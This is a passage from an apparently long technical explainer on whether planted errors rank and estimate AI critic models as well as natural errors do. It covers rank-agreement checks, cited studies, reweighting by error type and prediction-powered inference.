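Low agreement can be misleading too, because a small set of natural errors may not rank the critics reliably. To check, the team repeatedly splits its natural errors at random into two halves of 150, ranks the critics on each half, and calculates the coefficient between the two rankings. Then it compares rankings from random draws of 150 planted errors with rankings from the natural halves. The samples have to be the same size because smaller ones give noisier rankings.

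If the planted errors agree with a natural half about as well as the other natural half does, they rank these critics as well as additional natural errors would. If they agree less well, the gap comes from how planted errors differ from natural ones. If the natural halves disagree, the team has too little data to judge. It has enough for A and B because, if the results are independent, B would lead in both halves in about 99% of the splits. But detection bias affects both halves equally, so this check can't show how the critics would rank on errors that nobody found.

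### The same order with no fault family in common

Kwok and colleagues compared rankings on injected and real faults for a related task. In DataTrace, a model investigates a data pipeline that produces a wrong result and must name the object that caused it. Most of the faults are injected, but the researchers also collected real incidents from public code repositories, keeping only those where the problem appeared before the repair and disappeared after it.

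They made two comparisons, each with three models:

| Model | Injected faults located | Real faults located |
|---|---|---|
| *First comparison* | | |
| GPT-5 | 43% | 70% |
| GPT-5 mini | 19% | 45% |
| GPT-4o mini | 11% | 10% |
| *Expanded comparison* | | |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 69% | 97% (38 of 39) |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 41% | 5% (2 of 40) |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 20% | 0% (0 of 40) |

The models ranked in the same order on injected and real faults in both comparisons, so Spearman's ρ was 1. But in the first comparison, the total variation distance between the fault families was also 1.0, meaning the injected and real faults had no families in common. The real faults were almost all logic mistakes that raised no error message, while the injected ones were mostly structural faults with a mix of silent and visible symptoms. The number of steps between a fault and its visible effect also differed.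 A matching order is therefore poor evidence that injected faults resemble real ones.

The evidence for the matching order is thin, though. The first comparison used only ten real incidents, with two attempts by each model. In the expanded comparison, second place depends on two incidents that DeepSeek's model solved and Google's didn't. If the two models were equally good and solved two incidents between them, DeepSeek's would have solved both about a quarter of the time. The expanded comparison was also less well controlled, because its injected faults came from the whole benchmark and its real ones from a single family of databases.

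The models in the expanded comparison were already easy to separate. For their main leaderboard of seven models, Kwok and colleagues resampled the 13 test environments 4,000 times and ranked the models each time. The 95% interval for rank covered only first place for GPT-5.6 Sol, fourth to fifth for DeepSeek V4 Flash, and sixth to seventh for Gemini 3.5 Flash. Kimi K3 and Claude Sonnet 5, which both had an interval of second to third, would have been a harder test, but neither was in the comparison with real faults.

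Success rates on injected faults hardly carried over to real ones. GPT-5.6 Sol did 29 points better on real faults, and DeepSeek V4 Flash did 36 points worse. The ranking stayed the same because the shift favoured the model that was already ahead. A shift of that size in the other direction would have reversed the ranking.

Kwok and colleagues write that three models are too few and that their results don't establish "a general ranking guarantee". Finding out whether a fourth or fifth model would also keep its place in the ranking requires testing more models, preferably from different families and close to each other in ability. Resampling the faults shows only how the same three models might have ranked on other faults.

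### CriticGPT on inserted and detected bugs

In 2024, McAleese and colleagues plotted several critics by how often their critiques included the known bug in code with inserted bugs, and how often their critiques of code with detected bugs missed no severe problem. They gave no correlation coefficient. On both axes, every critic beat a version of ChatGPT with less training, so the broad order carried over.

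The exception was CriticGPT trained with reinforcement learning alone, which missed far fewer inserted bugs than ChatGPT did, but whose critiques could be less comprehensive than ChatGPT's on detected bugs. This resembles the reversal between A and B, except that the two axes measure different things. A cautious critic may mention the known bug and leave out another severe one, so it can do well on the first measure and badly on the second. McAleese and colleagues describe this version as more conservative and add that it was trained with less computing power than ChatGPT. It also tended to overlook error types that were rare among the inserted bugs, which probably contributed too.

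Contractors saw a description of the known bug for both inserted and detected bugs, so the researchers could have plotted the same measure on both axes. The researchers did report preferences for both sets. Contractors preferred model critiques to human ones more than 80% of the time on code with inserted bugs, and they preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones 63% of the time on code with detected bugs.

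For most of the project, the main measure of progress was how often a critic found inserted bugs. Relying on planted errors in this way can make an initially sound ranking unreliable, because a team that tries many versions of a critic and keeps whichever does best on planted errors will gradually favour versions that suit those errors in particular. The team should therefore repeat the comparison with natural errors during development, using ones it hasn't already used to choose between versions.

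### Correct code and the level of the scores

The 2022 detector from He and colleagues lost 7 points of precision and 56 points of recall when tested on real bugs instead of planted ones. When they then added enough correct code to imitate real projects, precision fell to 3%. A different kind of neural network had similar losses, whether it had trained on randomly planted bugs or on bugs chosen by a learned selector.

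The last drop came from the correct code alone. The more correct code a detector reads, the more false alarms it raises, while the number of bugs it can find stays the same. For example, the invented team's critic B finds 60% of natural errors and objects to 12% of correct answers. Assuming every objection to a flawed answer is right, 83% of its objections are right when half of all answers are flawed, but only 36% are right when one answer in ten is flawed. The final test data that He and colleagues built for variable misuses had about 183 correct functions for every faulty one.

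Detection rates don't show this drop, because adding correct code doesn't change the share of bugs that a detector finds. A ranking by detection rate can therefore carry over perfectly and still put the wrong critic first. If 10 of 1,000 answers are flawed, a critic that finds 70% of errors and objects to 20% of correct answers would find 7 errors and raise 198 false alarms. A critic that finds 50% and objects to 5% would find 5 errors and raise about 50 false alarms. Many teams would prefer the second critic, although it ranks lower on any set of only flawed answers.

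The detector scored almost perfectly on planted bugs. When several detectors find almost every planted bug, the differences between their scores are tiny and mostly due to chance. Planted errors therefore have to be hard enough to show which detectors are better, even if the team doesn't care whether the scores are realistic.

### Rankings of other systems

Few studies compare rankings of critics, but researchers in neighbouring fields have asked whether synthetic tests rank other systems correctly. Their results suggest that the answer depends on how the systems differ.

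*Can we Evaluate RAGs with Synthetic Data?* (van Elburg, van der Putten and Marx, 2025) studied systems that retrieve relevant passages from a collection of documents before answering a question. Its two experiments compared rankings on questions that GPT-4o had written with rankings on questions from people. The first experiment ranked four retrieval settings, which differed in how many passages the system could retrieve and whether it discarded poor matches. Kendall's τ between the two rankings, averaged over eight measures of quality, ranged from 0.44 to 0.75 across four collections of documents. The second experiment kept the retrieval settings fixed and ranked up to five language models that wrote the answers. In that experiment, the averages ranged from −0.33 to 0.29.

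The researchers suggest that different models write in different styles, which makes their ranking more sensitive to the wording of questions. The synthetic questions were also simpler and more specific, and may have favoured GPT-4o, one of the ranked models. With only four or five systems, each coefficient is very uncertain, and the researchers did no significance tests. The models are also old. Still, the contrast suggests that a planted set that correctly ranks several settings of one critic may misrank critics built on different models.

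In *What Has Been Lost with Synthetic Evaluation?*, Gill, Ravichander and Marasovic (2025) had language models write new versions of two reading comprehension tests, one about negation and one about quantities. The new questions were often valid and much cheaper to produce than the originals, but easier for language models to answer. On the new negation test, the models also ranked in a different order than on the original. Gill and colleagues conclude that such tests can't yet reliably replace tests written by people, even for comparing models.

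*LLM as a Meta-Judge* (Eigler, Libovický and Hurych, 2026) ranked automatic metrics, which are programs that score a text by comparing it with a reference. This comes closer to ranking critics, because a metric, like a critic, has to detect errors. A language model altered correct texts at six levels, from a harmless paraphrase to severe invention. The researchers measured how well each metric's scores followed the level of damage and, separately, people's ratings of real output. This gave two rankings of the metrics, which they compared using Spearman's ρ.

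For questions about local knowledge in Czech, ρ reached 0.96 and stayed high when the researchers reworded the instructions for planting errors. For news summaries, it ranged from 0.04 to 0.83, depending on which model planted the errors and whether its instructions included examples. The same critics could probably rank differently on errors from two injectors, so a team that changes its injector should check the ranking again.

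The study also includes a real case of weak metrics raising the agreement. For translation from Czech to Ukrainian, ρ was between 0.79 and 0.95, while for English to Czech it was between 0.28 and 0.49. Eigler and colleagues found that one metric, ROUGE, had discarded all Cyrillic letters and so failed on Ukrainian text. Any reasonable test would rank such a metric near the bottom. The study also entered each of the seven metrics in several configurations, so the failure probably affected more than one place in the ranking. Leaving out ROUGE would have shown how well the damaged texts ranked the metrics that worked.

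Luo and colleagues ranked eight techniques for ordering software tests so that faults show up early, once on 357 real faults and once on more than 35,000 mutants. Kendall's τ between the two rankings was only 0.14 when they measured how early in the order the tests exposed each fault, and 0.57 when they also took running time into account. By the simpler measure, the technique that came first on mutants came last on real faults.

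The technique that went from first to last accounts for much of the disagreement. Eight techniques form 28 pairs, and a τ of 0.14 means that 16 pairs kept their order and 12 reversed. Seven of the 12 involve that technique, and without it τ would be 0.52. The team should publish the two rankings as well as τ, because τ alone may not show whether a planted set scrambles the whole ranking or badly misplaces one technique.

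By the simpler measure, a follow-up test also found no significant differences between the techniques on real faults. The ranking on real faults may therefore be largely noise, in which case no set of mutants could match it reliably. Comparing the rankings from two halves of the real faults would have shown how much agreement was possible.

Luo and colleagues also found that realistic scores don't guarantee a realistic ranking. With all the mutants, the techniques scored about 20% too high on average. After they removed trivial and redundant mutants, the scores were only about 3% too low, but τ for the simpler measure fell slightly, from 0.14 to −0.07.

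### Agreement from a shared cause

Two rankings can also agree because another factor, such as the number of comments a critic writes, raises the scores on both sets. McAleese and colleagues found that a critique with more claims is more likely to include any particular bug, and that critics that invent more bugs also catch more real ones. Suppose a team tests five versions of one critic, which write one to five comments per answer. Each comment has a 20% chance of catching a planted error and a 10% chance of catching a natural one, whatever the errors look like. Going from one comment to five raises the detection rate from 20% to 67% on planted errors and from 10% to 41% on natural ones. The versions finish in the same order on both sets, so τ is 1, but this shows only that more comments find more errors, not that the planted errors resemble the natural ones.

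Some of the agreement in OpenAI's plot probably arose this way. Several of the critics used a search method that wrote critiques of different lengths and kept the best one, judged by a learned score and a bonus for the number of passages quoted. These critics generally did better on both sets than the ones they were built on, and McAleese and colleagues attribute the improvement to both the added length and the selection. In the retrieval experiments, systems that read more passages usually scored higher on both synthetic and human questions. Running time may have had a similar effect in Luo and colleagues' study, because a technique that runs slow tests first scores lower on both real and planted faults.

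Software testers have studied this problem most closely for test suite size. A larger suite tends to kill more mutants and find more real faults, so the two scores can rise together even if mutants and real faults have little in common. *Are Mutation Scores Correlated with Real Fault Detection?* (Papadakis, Shin and colleagues, 2018) found only weak correlations between mutation scores and real fault detection after controlling for size. However, the suites with the highest mutation scores found significantly more real faults than randomly chosen suites of the same size. Mutants were therefore useful for improving a suite, but poor at predicting how many real faults it would find.

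A team can control for length in the same way by comparing critics at the same number of comments. If the critics write different numbers of comments, the team can count only the first three from each. It can then check, as Papadakis and colleagues did, whether the critics that rank highest on planted errors find more natural errors than the average critic with the same number of comments.

General ability is harder to control for. A much stronger model will usually be the better critic on both kinds of error, so a ranking based on planted errors can correctly place it above a weaker one for that reason alone. This doesn't show that the ranking would be correct for critics built on equally strong models, which differ mainly in which errors they detect. The team can check by calculating τ separately for critics built on models of similar strength, although each group will often have only two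 or three critics.

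## Explaining and correcting a mismatch

Critic A found 70% of the planted errors but only 50% of the natural ones. The hypothetical team wants to know why, and whether its 400 planted errors are still useful. Part of the gap comes from a difference in the mix of error types, and the team can correct this part with arithmetic. The rest comes from differences between planted and natural errors of the same type, and correcting it usually takes new data.

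### How far a detection rate can move

Let *x* be a whole item, meaning the task, the flawed answer and the error in it. If the critic finds the error with probability *d*(*x*), the difference between its two detection rates is

Σₓ *d*(*x*) [P(*x*) − Q(*x*)]

Since *d*(*x*) lies between 0 and 1, this sum is largest for a critic that finds every error more common among the planted ones and misses all the others. For that critic, the sum equals the total variation distance. For any critic, therefore,

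|rate on planted errors − rate on natural errors| ≤ TV(P, Q)

*On choosing and bounding probability metrics* defines the distance as half the largest gap between a function's averages under the two distributions, taken over all functions with values from −1 to 1. Setting the function to 2*d* − 1 gives the same bound.

Unlike the limit from the team's table of types, this one holds even if the critic finds errors of the same type at different rates. But the team can't use it to predict a detection rate, because none of its tests gives an upper limit on the distance between whole items. It can only use the bound in reverse, to infer a minimum distance from A's fall of 0.20. The distance is probably at least 0.20, or at least 0.13 using the lower end of the 95% interval. The classifier's accuracy already implied a minimum of about 0.36, so A's fall adds nothing. It would be more useful if the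 classifier had been too weak to tell the samples apart.

The bound is even looser for rankings. One critic's rate can rise while another's falls, so the gap between them can change by up to twice the distance. With a distance of 0.36, only a lead of more than 72 percentage points would be guaranteed to hold.

### Splitting critic A's fall

The team breaks down both critics' results on planted errors by type. The last column is each type's share of natural errors divided by its share of planted ones.

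| Type | A finds | B finds | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | 0.80 | 0.65 | 0.55 |
| Interface misuse | 0.70 | 0.65 | 1.00 |
| Missing requirement | 0.30 | 0.60 | 4.00 |
| Edge case | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.67 |

A is good at logic errors, which the contractors plant most, and bad at missing requirements, which the generator makes most. If A found each type as often among natural errors as among planted ones, its overall rate on natural errors would be

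0.30 × 0.80 + 0.20 × 0.70 + 0.40 × 0.30 + 0.10 × 0.60 = 0.56

The mix of types therefore accounts for 14 of the 20 points (0.70 to 0.56), and the other 6 (0.56 to 0.50) come from within the types. In general, if *d*ₖ is the critic's rate on planted errors of type *k* and *d*′ₖ its rate on natural ones,

fall = Σₖ (*p*ₖ − *q*ₖ) *d*ₖ + Σₖ *q*ₖ (*d*ₖ − *d*′ₖ)

The 14 points are about five times their standard error. The 6 points could be due to chance, since their 95% interval runs from roughly −2 to 14. The team should still look at each type separately, because a large drop in one type and a rise in another can cancel out. It won't learn much about edge cases, though, because with only 30 natural ones, the interval for A's rate extends about 18 points either way.

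The same calculation moves critic B from 0.64 to about 0.63, against an observed 0.60. Reweighting alone therefore puts B ahead of A. The team can do this before running any critic on natural errors, because they only need to know how common each type is among those errors. The change in mix explains about 13 of the 16 points that A lost relative to B.

B's reweighted lead is only about 1.4 standard errors if the critics' results are independent, because it depends heavily on 40 missing requirements, of which A found 12 and B found 24. This lead is a good reason to doubt that A ranks first, but not enough to conclude that B does. If reviewers overlook some types of natural error more than others, reweighting also carries that bias into the estimate.

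*Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky, 2023) splits a fall in performance between two datasets into three parts, each with its own remedy. In its example, a model trained on census data from West Virginia to predict whether people have a job was right 70% of the time there and 61% of the time in Maryland. Maryland may have more people of the kinds the model already predicted poorly, in which case reweighting the training data can help. Similar people may have different chances of having a job in the two states, which calls for new data or more information about each person. Maryland may also have kinds of people who are rare in West Virginia, in which case someone has to survey them.

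The team's missing requirements are an example of the first problem, because the contractors planted some but too few. The `< end` error and the shortened loop are closer to the second, because they share a label but a critic finds them at different rates. An error type that nobody planted would be an example of the third.

How much of the mismatch falls within types depends on how finely the team divides them. If the team split edge cases into those a reader can spot from the code alone and those that require knowing the task, some of the difference within types might become a difference in the mix of types. But some difference within types will probably remain whatever features the team chooses. *Beyond Reweighting* (2024) reports that shifts in observed features don't fully explain the total shift between two populations, but can help predict the unobserved part. If that also holds for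 errors, a team that finds a large mismatch in the mix of types should expect differences within types too.

### What reweighting costs

Reweighting lets each planted missing requirement count as four errors and each planted logic error as about half of one. The estimate then leans on fewer errors, and a standard approximation for the effective sample size is

(Σᵢ *w*ᵢ)² / Σᵢ *w*ᵢ² = 400² / 812 ≈ 197

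The 400 planted errors carry about as much information as 197 would if their mix matched that of the models' own errors. If A had found 16 missing requirements instead of 12, its reweighted rate would have been 4 percentage points higher.

Planting more of the scarce type is a much better use of money than planting more of every type. Another 100 missing requirements would raise the effective sample size from 197 to about 451, while another 100 errors in the old proportions would raise it only to 246.

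Reweighting can't correct for a type of error that was never planted, because its weight would be its natural share divided by zero. Suppose the contractors had planted no missing requirements. The other three types would contribute 0.44 to A's reweighted rate, and missing requirements, which make up 40% of natural errors, could contribute anything from 0 to 0.40. The team could conclude only that A finds between 44% and 84% of natural errors, and even that range assumes that planted and natural errors don't differ within the other three types.

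### Weights from a classifier

The classifier from the test of Lopez-Paz and Oquab can also supply weights, without any fixed types. If *s*(*x*) is its estimated probability that *x* is planted, and both samples count equally in training, the weight is

*w*(*x*) = (1 − *s*(*x*)) / *s*(*x*) ≈ Q(*x*) / P(*x*)

A classifier that used only the error type would give a missing requirement a probability of 0.10/(0.10 + 0.40) = 0.20 of being planted, and so a weight of 4, the same as in the table. A classifier that uses the whole answer can also give more weight to the planted logic errors that look most like the generator's own.

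This requires a more accurate classifier than the two-sample test did, because the weight depends on the exact score. A planted answer with a score of 0.02 gets a weight of 49, and one with a score of 0.01 gets 99, but very few classifiers are accurate enough for that difference to be meaningful. The scores should at least come from cross-validation, since a classifier tends to be overconfident about answers it was trained on.

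The problem gets worse as the classifier separates the samples better. Suppose it gives 390 of the 400 planted errors a score of 0.99 and the other ten a score of 0.20. Those ten carry 91% of the total weight, and the effective sample size is about 12. The average weight should be close to 1. Here it is 0.11, which suggests that most natural errors have no counterpart in the planted set (or that the scores are badly off). Bischoff and colleagues point out that a classifier accuracy of 1.0 means the two samples hardly overlap, in which case reweighting can't correct the mismatch.

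If the classifier relies on the contractors' use of double quotation marks, the weights will be highest for the few planted bugs with single quotation marks, which shrinks the effective sample without correcting the mismatch. The team would probably do better to base the weights on a short list of features that affect whether a critic finds an error, such as the error's type and whether a reader has to know the task to notice it.

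Cai and colleagues avoid extreme weights by comparing the samples only where they overlap. They give a planted answer the weight 1 − *s*(*x*) and a natural one *s*(*x*), so no weight exceeds 1. The resulting estimate is more stable, but it covers only errors that both samples contain, whereas the team set out to estimate the critic's detection rate on all natural errors.

### Correcting a large sample with a small one

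If we pooled the two samples and treated all 700 errors as real, A would have found 430 of 700, or 61%, with a 95% interval of about 58% to 65%. This interval is narrow, but it is far from A's observed rate on natural errors. *Should I use Synthetic Data for That?* (2026) warns that treating synthetic data as real generally gives intervals that contain the true value either less often or more often than their stated confidence level.

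*Prediction-powered inference* is a way to use cheap, possibly biased measurements without inheriting their bias. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, assume a small sample of *n* items with true outcomes *Y* and a much larger sample of *N* items without them. A model makes a prediction *f* for every item in both. The estimate of the average outcome is

(average of *f* over the *N* items) − (average of *f* − *Y* over the *n* items)

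The second term measures how far off the predictions are and subtracts it. The 95% interval is the estimate plus or minus

1.96 √(σ²(*f* − *Y*)/*n* + σ²(*f*)/*N*)

where σ² is a variance. Good predictions make *f* − *Y* small and the interval narrow, while bad ones widen it but don't bias it. To show that more than 20% of galaxies have spiral arms, Angelopoulos and colleagues needed 189 hand-labelled images with predictions and 449 without.

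Applying the method naively to planted errors gains nothing. Subtracting the gap between the samples from A's rate on planted errors gives 0.70 − (0.70 − 0.50) = 0.50, which is just A's rate on natural errors. The correction needs a prediction for each individual natural error, which planted errors don't provide.

But the planted set can supply such predictions. Suppose the team has labelled the types of 3,000 further natural errors, but nobody has judged A's critiques of them. For each error, the team uses A's rate on planted errors of the same type as the prediction. These predictions average 0.55 over the 3,000 errors. On the 300 errors for which people have judged A's critiques, the predictions average 0.56 and A's actual rate is 0.50, so the predictions are 0.06 too high on average. The corrected estimate is 0.55 − 0.06 = 0.49.

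The gain in precision is small. If A's rate is 6 points lower on natural errors of every type, the interval shrinks from ±5.7 points to ±5.1, about the same as if people had judged 363 errors instead of 300. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) gives a rule of thumb that the saving in labelled items is about R², the share of the variation in outcomes that the predictions explain. The gain here fits that rule, since error type explains about 19% of the variation in whether A finds an error. The rule becomes unreliable with fewer than 20 labelled items. A language model that judges whether A's critique describes the error might predict the human verdict much better, but that method would not use the planted errors.

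A tuning parameter λ, which multiplies *f* in both terms, protects against poor predictions, since the method ignores the predictions when λ = 0. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) notes that the estimate stays unbiased for any fixed λ, and *PPI++* (2023) describes how to choose λ automatically. *AutoEval Done Right* (Boyeau, Angelopoulos and colleagues, 2024) used the method with a tuned λ to score and rank five image classifiers. This was equivalent to having about 50% more labelled images, and the rankings were closer to the true one than those from labelled images alone.

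Several newer methods deal with items that are synthetic from start to finish, as planted errors are:

- Byun, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Valid Inference with Imperfect Synthetic Data*, generate each synthetic text from one real text, so that results on the two are correlated. The team could model each planted error on one natural error, including many natural errors that nobody has judged. If the critic tends to find both or miss both, the planted results sharpen the estimate. If the results are unrelated, including them does no harm in large samples.
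- Bashari, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *General Synthetic-Powered Inference*, run a significance test three times. It counts as significant if the real data pass at the 5% level, or if they pass at a looser level such as 7% and the pooled data pass at 5%. However bad the synthetic data are, the false alarm rate can't exceed 7%. To test whether B beats A, the team would get no help from its current planted errors, because they favour A.
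- Tan and Zrnic (2026), in *Valid Inference with Synthetic Data via Task Exchangeability*, need no real data for the case at hand. They learn from earlier cases how far synthetic results tend to be from real ones, then widen or shift the interval accordingly. In an example with simulated survey answers, they used 33 comparisons from the previous survey.

The method of Tan and Zrnic looks most useful to a team that repeats the exercise for each new generator. If the team has measured the gap for nine earlier generators, there is at least a 90% probability that the gap for the tenth will be no larger than the largest of those nine. This holds only if the tenth is not systematically different from the others. A much stronger generator probably is different, since it makes fewer of the easy errors.

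### From mismatch to remedy

| Measured mismatch | Use most at risk | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Type frequencies differ, but every type occurs in the planted set | Estimating; ranking, if critics have different strengths | Reweight, and plant more of the scarce types |
| A type is missing from the planted set | Training, estimating and ranking | Plant that type |
| A classifier separates errors of the same type by editing traces or style | Training, because the critic may learn the traces | Plant again without the traces |
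| A classifier separates them by the errors themselves | Training and estimating | Plant errors where the generator tends to fail |
| The injector rarely produces the generator's own errors | Training and estimating | Change the injector, or train on natural errors |
| Tests or a panel of critics respond differently to the two samples | Estimating and ranking | Plant different errors |
| People find planted errors easier or harder | Estimating | Reweight by difficulty if the ranges overlap; otherwise plant different errors |
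| Severe errors that are hard to find are scarce in the planted set | Estimating how much serious harm gets through | Collect natural errors of this kind, and use them as models for planting |
| Critics change places on natural errors | Ranking | Reweight by type; if the order still differs, rank on natural errors |
| The natural sample contains only errors that are easy to notice | All three, because every comparison relies on it | Collect natural errors by checking every answer |

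Reweighting is the cheapest of these remedies and takes an afternoon, so it makes sense to try it before paying for new errors. It helps with estimates and rankings, but a critic is still trained only on planted errors.

As with new versions of a critic, the team should test any correction on natural errors that it didn't use to pick the weights or instruct its contractors.
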